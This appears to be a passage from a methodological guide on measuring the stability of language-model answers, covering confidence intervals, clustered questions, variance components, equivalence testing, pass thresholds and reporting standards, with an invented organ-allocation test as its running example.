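The *Wilson interval* also uses a normal curve, but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate instead of using only the observed rate. The *Bayesian interval* here starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the answers. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these. They consider the exact interval too wide on average, a result of its guarantee to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. That guarantee is useful for claims of near-perfect stability, where too narrow an interval would be most misleading.

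None of these four methods accounts for grouped answers. Bowyer and colleagues do so with a Bayesian model in which each group has its own rate, scattered around an overall rate, and a number d controls how tightly the group rates cluster. The intraclass correlation ρ is 1 ÷ (1 + d), so a d of 0.25 corresponds to a ρ of 0.8. They estimate the overall rate and d by trying many combinations of the two and giving more weight to those that fit the observed counts.

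When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, only the Bayesian method had the right coverage at every sample size. Miller's clustered standard errors gave coverage that was too low on small tests. The comparison favours the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues generated data under other assumptions, its coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal-approximation intervals.

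The two papers disagree about small samples but agree that an evaluator has to allow for grouping. In the orthodontic study, pooling the repeats made the interval about five times too narrow for a claim about orthodontic questions in general. Using a normal interval instead of a better one for 30 question averages would matter much less.

### Questions that share a source

Questions can also resemble one another. An evaluator who needs 100 organ questions might write ten templates and make ten versions of each by changing the ages and the organ. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (November 2026), Qiu measured how this affects precision.

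Qiu tested a small mathematics model from the Qwen family on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across random selections of problems. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

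An evaluator can predict this loss before running the test. Qiu estimated ρ from the templates behind 15 of the original questions and got 0.74. With ten versions per template, the standard deviation should grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. The actual factor on the other questions was 3.5. The formula underestimated it because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template tests used a large share of the 250 available, so they overlapped heavily and gave unusually similar scores. After Qiu corrected for this, the prediction was 3.49 and the measured value 3.52.

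For the interval itself, widening by the plain factor of 2.8 worked better, bringing coverage back to 93%. Resampling whole templates from the finished test, a method related to Miller's, reached only 85% coverage, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Information from an earlier test can improve that estimate.

The loss depends heavily on the type of source. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where ρ was only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu warns that ρ is specific to each combination of model and test, so a value from one model may not apply to another. Pilots with fewer than about 15 sources gave unreliable predictions.

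If organ templates behave like mathematics templates, 12 questions made from three templates give less information than four unrelated questions. The same applies to conversations. The first version of ContextEcho had three donated coding sessions, so it had three sources, no matter how many points the researchers tested in each.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

In practice, evaluators often repeat each question about five times and average the answers, as Żatuchin (2026), in *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, points out. Whether five is a sensible number depends on where the variation comes from. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in a model's scores into three parts, which add up to the total:

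- differences between questions
- differences between wordings of the same question
- differences between repeats of the same wording

According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), an evaluator can reduce the error that comes from questions, wordings and repeats by sampling more of each. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce the effect of using only one model version, temperature or scoring method. She has to test several of these or report how much the result depends on the choice.

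Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, turns a split of this kind into a rule for the number of repeats. The method is for companies that want to know how often chat models recommend their brands. In theory, it separates sampling, wording, model, and version or date, along with interactions between them. In the published analysis, Żatuchin estimates only two variances, one between *cells* (a cell is one question put to one model) and one between repeats within a cell. The reliability of a cell's average over n repeats is:

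G = cell variance ÷ (cell variance + repeat variance ÷ n)

Solving this for a G of 0.80, a common target, gives the rule:

n = 4 × repeat variance ÷ cell variance

Żatuchin calculated G for the number of brands that models named, on a logarithmic scale. For 250 different questions put to three models, the cell variance was 0.414 and the repeat variance 0.080. G was 0.96 with five repeats, and a single answer per question was enough to reach 0.80. For five wordings of one question about gifts, all put to Gemini, the repeat variance was similar, at 0.082, but the cell variance was only 0.006, so G with five repeats was 0.27. Reaching 0.80 would take about 56 repeats, and the data were too sparse to put an upper limit on that number.

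Gemini's G is low on the gift question because the five wordings gave nearly the same average. Like the intraclass correlation, G is low when the things being compared are alike. Small differences between wordings indicate stability, so an evaluator who quotes G as a stability score would misread the low value as instability.

Five repeats can give a high G and still be too few to compare two versions of a question. In Żatuchin's simulations, a standard test with five repeats of each version detected a large difference in brand counts only 15% to 19% of the time, and an 80% chance of detection took 15 to 25 repeats. Differences in framework labels are no easier to detect. If rewording an organ question lowers the share of "need first" answers from 80% to 50%, the evaluator needs about 40 repeats of each wording for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

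The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats, such as 10 to 12 for a study meant to confirm a finding. Żatuchin withdrew them after discovering that they came from synthetic data that the analysis code had substituted for the real data. The corrected version recommends a pilot of about ten repeats, followed by the rule above. The underlying formula has better support. In three data sets from other researchers, it predicted the reliability of longer runs closely in 37 of 39 cases and partly in the other two. One data set contained 100 rounds of a political questionnaire, and the first ten rounds predicted the reliability of 50-round averages to within 0.04. None of the three data sets was about brands, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells a product based on the method, so the brand results still need independent confirmation.

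### Spending the next 100 calls

Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often a model reasons from "need first" in organ questions generally. She runs a pilot with 12 questions, two wordings of each and five repeats of each wording, which makes 120 answers. She scores an answer 1 if it is "need first" and 0 if it isn't, and then works upwards from the repeats. (All the figures are invented.)

1. **Repeats.** Answers to the same wording have an average variance of 0.08.
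2. **Wordings.** The averages for two wordings of the same question have a variance of 0.046. Random variation between repeats accounts for 0.08 ÷ 5 = 0.016 of that, which leaves 0.03 for wording.
3. **Questions.** The averages for the 12 questions have a variance of 0.103. Wordings and repeats together account for 0.046 ÷ 2 = 0.023, which leaves 0.08 for the questions themselves.

The variance of the overall share is each component divided by the number of things sampled at that level:

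0.08 ÷ 12 + 0.03 ÷ 24 + 0.08 ÷ 120 = 0.0086

The standard error is the square root of the variance, or 9.3 percentage points. The first term makes up more than three-quarters of the variance. The last term makes up 8%, and it is the only one that more repeats can reduce. The table shows what another 100 calls would achieve if every question counts equally in the final average.

| Use of the next 100 calls | Standard error |
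|---|---|
| None | 9.3 points |
| About four more repeats of every wording | 9.1 points |
| 20 new wordings of the old questions, five repeats each | 8.8 points |
| 10 new questions, two wordings, five repeats each | 6.8 points |
| 25 new questions, two wordings, two repeats each | 5.5 points |
| 50 new questions, two wordings, one answer each | 4.6 points |

Adding questions helps most, whatever the variances, because each new question brings new wordings and new repeats, so all three terms shrink. The sizes of the three components show how much improvement the work of writing new questions would bring. If they were 0.01 for questions, 0.01 for wordings and 0.17 for repeats, adding repeats alone would achieve about half the improvement of ten new questions, with nothing to write.

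The last row has the smallest standard error, but with one answer per wording she couldn't tell a change caused by the wording from random variation. The 25-question plan would let her distinguish them, and its standard error is only 0.9 points larger, so it is probably the better choice for a test of stability. Both standard errors are accurate only if the new questions differ from one another as much as the first 12 do. If she makes them from a few templates, the true standard error will be larger than the one in the table.

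The pilot had only 12 questions, so the variance components are rough estimates. The true variance behind the 0.103 could plausibly be half as large or more than twice as large. She should recalculate the split when the new answers arrive.

If she instead wants to know whether the model is stable on one particular question, perhaps because a hospital plans to ask it, she should use all 100 calls on that question. Nine "need first" answers out of ten give an exact interval of 55% to nearly 100%, whereas 99 out of 110 give about 83% to 95%.

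If she wants to know whether a new model version reasons differently, she should ask it the pilot's 24 wordings about four times each. A question that draws mostly "need first" answers from one version will probably do the same with the other, so most of the variation between questions cancels out when she compares them. The standard error of the difference on those 12 questions would be about 3.9 points, all from variation between repeats. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation between repeats usually exceeds variation between questions in such paired comparisons, so extra repeats are worth running here.

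## Choosing and reporting a threshold for stability

An interval shows how much drift is plausible given the data, but the evaluator still has to decide how much is acceptable. Many evaluators borrow a cut-off from human testing. Others set a pass mark, such as nine matching answers out of ten, or report that a test found no significant change. All three practices can make an unstable model look stable.

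### Where the usual cut-offs come from

The 0.70 cut-off for reliability usually goes back to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally wrote that 0.70 was enough in the early stages of research. He saw little benefit in going much beyond 0.80 for basic research, but wanted at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individual people. Researchers often cite him for 0.70, whatever their purpose.

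The verbal labels come from three other sources. Domenic Cicchetti published one set for the intraclass correlation in 1994, and Terry Koo and Mae Li published a stricter set in 2016. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the labels for kappa in 1977, using neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis as their example, and called the divisions between their labels arbitrary.

| Source | Statistic | Labels |
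|---|---|---|
| Cicchetti | Intraclass correlation | Poor below 0.40, fair to 0.59, good to 0.74, excellent from 0.75 |
| Koo and Li | Intraclass correlation | Poor below 0.50, moderate to 0.75, good to 0.90, excellent above that |
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Slight to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, substantial to 0.80, almost perfect above that |

An intraclass correlation of 0.60 is therefore "good" or "moderate" depending on which paper the evaluator cites, and it fails the 0.70 cut-off.

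In *Elder-Sim*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of label to chat agents that play older adults, relatives and care staff. Each agent had target scores for five personality traits. Over repeated runs of the same scenarios, the intraclass correlation was between 0.85 and 0.96, which the researchers called consistently high. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different items on the same trait correlate, ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, which they called "acceptable to excellent".

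Neither statistic shows how often an agent departed from its assigned personality. The intraclass correlation is probably high partly because the agents' personalities differ so much. The care staff, for example, are typically conscientious and agreeable, while the older adults are typically anxious and withdrawn. Alpha compares items with one another, so it doesn't measure change between runs. In his review of psychological research on language models, Lin also warns that a model can get an artificially high alpha by agreeing with nearly every socially desirable item.

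The same amount of drift can even produce opposite results. Suppose two models each keep their usual framework in 95% of their answers to every organ question. The first usually answers "need first" to half the questions and "benefit first" to the other half, while the second usually answers "need first" to all of them. If those are the only two labels, the intraclass correlation across questions is 0.81 for the first model and 0 for the second, because the second model's mix of answers is the same for every question.

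These conventions describe how well a test separates people, or how well raters agree. How much drift is tolerable depends on its consequences. A hospital where a clinician reviews every answer can accept more drift than one that enters the answers into a waiting list without review.

### How often a pass mark gives the wrong result

Suppose the evaluator calls a question stable if at least nine of ten runs keep the framework. If a model keeps it at a rate p, its chance of passing is the chance of exactly nine plus the chance of all ten:

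10 × p⁹ × (1 − p) + p¹⁰

The table compares this rule with one that has the same 90% bar but uses 100 runs.

| True rate of keeping the framework | Passes with 9 of 10 | Passes with 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A model that drifts in one answer out of five passes the ten-run test 38% of the time but the 100-run test less than 1% of the time. A model whose drift rate is exactly at the threshold still passes about half the time, even with more runs.

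It is safer to decide first which models should pass and which should fail. Suppose the evaluator wants a model with a true stability rate of 95% to pass at least 90% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 80% to pass no more than 5% of the time. The smallest test that meets both conditions uses 44 runs and requires at least 40 of them to be stable. The first model passes this test 93% of the time, and the second passes it 4% of the time.

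Requiring every question to pass makes the test much stricter. A model that keeps its framework 95% of the time on each of the 12 organ questions has only a 34% chance of keeping it in at least nine out of ten tries on every question.

### Why "no significant drift" is not stability

Suppose all ten answers to a question kept the framework in March and seven of ten did in June. *Fisher's exact test* calculates how often randomly splitting the 20 answers into two groups of ten would put all three drifted answers in the same group. This would happen 21% of the time, so p = 0.21 and the fall is not statistically significant. With ten answers on each date, the June count would have to drop to five for p to fall below 0.05.

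A 95% interval for the change, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from a rise of 4 percentage points to a fall of 60, so the data are compatible with both no drift and severe drift. If "not significant" counts as "stable", a stable result is easiest to get by running very few repeats.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first fixes the largest change she could tolerate, called the *margin*. After collecting the answers, she claims stability only if the whole interval for the change lies within the margin. (Statisticians often use a 90% interval for this, which gives at most a 5% risk of a false claim. A 95% interval is stricter.)

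With a margin of 10 points, a change from 95 of 100 to 93 of 100 would pass, because the interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 9. Ten out of ten on both dates would not pass, because with so few answers the interval extends 28 points in either direction. Even if every answer kept the framework, passing would require at least 35 answers on each date.

A change can also be statistically significant but small enough to tolerate. A fall from 970 of 1,000 to 950 of 1,000 has a p-value of about 0.02, but its 95% confidence interval is only 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

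ContextEcho, a study of long coding sessions by Ding and colleagues, used a margin of ±0.08 to test whether compaction changes a model's drift gap. The average change was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.019, which is inside the margin. That is reasonable evidence that compaction makes little difference on average. But the average gap in those sessions was only about 0.165, so the margin allowed for a change of nearly half that size. With a margin of ±0.05, the result would have been inconclusive.

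### How thresholds distort published results

An evaluator makes many choices before applying a threshold, and these can affect whether a model passes. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had language models label business texts and found that details such as the prompt's wording and the choice of model could shift the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They warn that a researcher could keep changing the prompt until it produced the desired result. An evaluator could do the same with a judge model in a stability test. If a model scores 87% under one labelling prompt and 92% under another, the evaluator can decide whether it passes a 90% threshold by choosing between the prompts.

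A researcher could also change the threshold. ContextEcho marks a model as drifting if its gap is at least 0.30 in either direction, and Ding and colleagues don't explain why they chose that figure. Seventeen of the 23 models met this threshold. Twenty would have met a threshold of 0.25, and eight would have met one of 0.50. GPT-5 just missed being marked as drifting, with a gap of 0.28. Its published averages are consistent with 60 scored answers in each condition, so a one-point change in a single answer's score could have changed that result.

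The threshold also does not account for how much data is behind each gap. The largest gap, 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, was based on five answers per condition, compared with 60 for the other models. When a second judge model scored the same Kimi answers, the gap was 0.20.

The 0.30 threshold is still useful for roughly sorting the models, and readers can try other thresholds because the paper lists every model's scores. The paper's broader claim that drift isn't confined to one company holds up well, since even the eight models with gaps of at least 0.50 come from six organisations.

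#### Reporting only the striking sessions

Small samples produce extreme results more often than large ones, so a researcher who publishes only the most striking sessions will mostly publish noise. Ding and colleagues reran several of their own surprising results and reported what happened:

- DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00 with five answers per condition, which would mean that a coding session made it behave more like a standard assistant. With 125 answers per condition, the gap was 0.44. (They had to use a different provider for the rerun.)
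- Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to drift at the very first step of a session, with a gap of 0.60. With five times as many answers, the gap was 0.24, and the interval included zero.
- On one programming task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 5.6 times as long per turn when its context included part of an earlier session. Over three runs, it was slightly faster with that context than without it.

All three first results would have cleared a generous threshold.

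Researchers can legitimately choose extreme sessions if they disclose the choice. In a later experiment, Ding and colleagues tested whether a reminder helped a model follow formatting instructions, and deliberately chose the 20 sessions from two coding tools that had the largest gaps. Without the reminder, the model followed the instructions 82% of the time. That figure comes from sessions where problems were most likely, so it shouldn't be treated as the rate in ordinary use.

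#### Testing many models or questions at once

Suppose an evaluator tests 12 models that all keep their framework only 80% of the time. Under the nine-of-ten rule, she should expect four or five to pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. If she names only those that passed, readers will think those models are stable, even though they are no more stable than the ones that failed.

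One remedy is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. The *Holm correction* multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In the formatting experiment, the reminder raised the pass rate by 8.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The interval excludes zero, but the corrected p-value was 0.073. The two also come from different statistical methods. Reporting only the interval would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

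#### Changing the questions during the test

An informal study posted online had a less obvious version of the same problem. In November 2025, its author held one session with each of six models, asking questions on "pattern drift" and thinking about thinking. If a model did nothing unusual, the author invented new questions for it.

The models are hard to compare because they were asked different numbers of questions. If each question has a 10% chance of producing an odd answer, a model that gets two questions has a 19% chance of giving at least one, and a model that gets ten has a 65% chance. The author also didn't record the model versions and kept the full text of only one reply.

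In the study, one of Mistral's models gave a different answer when the author repeated a question about its philosophical leanings word for word later in the conversation. This one case shows that such a change can happen, but not how often. ChatGPT showed no notable change even though the author tried every method on it, including those invented for other models. That is better evidence of stability than finding no change after two questions, but it still comes from a single session.

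The observations also suggest hypotheses to test properly. For example, Claude kept returning to drift after the author mentioned watching it for drift. An evaluator could send the same scripted remark in 100 fresh chats, leave it out of another 100, and count how often the model brings up drift in each group.

### Stable, drifting or undecided

Evaluators need a threshold for stability when the result informs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a hospital uses the model or whether a monitor raises an alarm. Fixing the threshold in advance also makes it harder for them to explain away a bad result.

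But a verdict of "stable" could mean that 91 out of 100 answers stayed consistent or that all 100 did, and a reader who tolerates less drift than the evaluator can't tell which. Publishing the full distribution lets readers apply their own threshold, although it leaves the hospital without a decision.

An evaluator can publish the counts and also give one of three verdicts. If she can tolerate a drift rate of 10%, a question is:

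- *stable* if the whole 95% interval for its drift rate is at or below 10%
- *drifting* if the whole interval is above 10%
- *undecided* if the interval extends to both sides of 10%

With 100 runs and exact intervals, she would call a question stable if at least 96 answers kept the framework and drifting if no more than 83 did. With only ten runs, she could not call any question stable, because a drift rate of up to 31% would be plausible even if all ten answers kept the framework. She would call a question drifting if six or fewer did.

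The next table shows how often each verdict would occur with 100 runs.

| True rate of keeping the framework | Stable | Undecided | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 0.1% | 19% | 81% |
| 90% | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| 95% | 44% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | over 99% | under 1% | under 0.1% |

The rule rarely gives a seriously wrong verdict, but it often gives no verdict at all. For a model with a true rate of 95%, the result is undecided more than half the time, even though the model's drift is within the tolerated limit. The evaluator can make undecided results less frequent by planning more runs.

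The rule also works for differences between averages. Here it is applied to some of ContextEcho's published gaps, with 0.30 in either direction as the margin:

| Model and test | Gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, ten sessions | 1.20 | 1.07 to 1.32 | Drifting |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, first step of one session | 0.68 | 0.28 to 1.08 | Undecided |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, first step of one session | 0.24 | −0.24 to 0.72 | Undecided |
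| Claude Fable 5.1, ten sessions | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.21 | Stable |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten sessions | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.06 | Stable |

Ding and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as drifting from the first step because the interval for its gap excludes zero. However, that interval extends slightly below the 0.30 margin, so the three-way rule leaves the question open. Fable 5.1's gap is probably real but smaller than the margin.

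These intervals don't account for the choice of judge model, which can affect the estimate more than sampling does. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 depending on which of five judges scored the answers. All five estimates were still well within 0.30.

### A minimum report

Existing guidance for researchers covers most of what a stability report needs. In his workflow for psychological research, Lin asks researchers to decide before they start what kind of claim they want to make, what their unit of analysis is, when they will stop collecting data and how they will handle multiple tests. Afterwards, they should report any departures from the plan and limit their claims to the models, versions and dates they tested. He also asks them to report the number of groups in the data and the intraclass correlation, so that readers can judge how much independent evidence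 there is.

Camuffo and colleagues add requirements for labelling with language models. Their protocol, still a preliminary draft, sets a budget for the number of prompts, repeated samples and models used to label each text. It also requires the researcher to state how she combined the labels and which part of the model's reply counts as the label.

They advise against using language models to label concepts whose meaning experts dispute. In the organ test, a judge model can reasonably label which principle an answer relied on, because people can check the label against the text. It shouldn't decide which principle is morally right.

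The evaluator also has to allow for testing 12 questions. If each verdict has a 2.5% risk of wrongly calling a question stable, the risk of at least one such mistake could reach 26%. Dividing the 2.5% by 12 keeps the overall risk below 2.5%. With 100 runs per question, this raises the minimum count for "stable" from 96 to 98 and lowers the maximum count for "drifting" from 83 to 80. The stricter rule also misses more stable questions, and one with a true rate of 95% now has only a 12% chance of a "stable" verdict.

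A completed report for the organ test might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the model keeps one framework on each of these 12 questions, asked in English in fresh chats |
| Model | Exact version and provider, reached through the API from 3 to 14 March |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, no system prompt, no web search |
| Questions | Full text of all 12, plus three that the evaluator dropped after the pilot and her reasons |
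| Repeats | 1,200 chats with one question each, 100 per question, spread over 12 days |
| Stopping rule | Exactly 100 chats per question |
| Unit of analysis | The question |
| Expected framework | The most common label for each question in a separate pilot of ten chats |
| Labelling | Two judge models with two prompts each, one sample per prompt; a person settles disagreements |
| Check on labels | Two people label 120 random answers without seeing the judges' labels; raw agreement, kappa and label counts |
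| Refusals | Counted as drift; nine in total |
| Tolerable drift | 10%, because a clinician reviews every answer |
| Verdicts | Stable at 98 or more, drifting at 80 or fewer, otherwise undecided |
| Answers that kept the framework | 100, 100, 100, 99, 99, 99, 98, 98, 96, 93, 88 and 71 |
| Result | Eight questions stable, three undecided, one drifting |
| Changes to the plan | 40 chats repeated after a server failure |
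| Files | Raw answers, prompts, labels and code |

The model kept its framework in 95% of the 1,200 answers, but readers could not tell from that figure alone that it did so in only 71 of the 100 answers to one question. If the evaluator had not accounted for the number of questions, she would have called the ninth one stable as well. Because she published the counts, a reader who can tolerate only 5% drift can work out that at most three of the 12 questions meet that limit.
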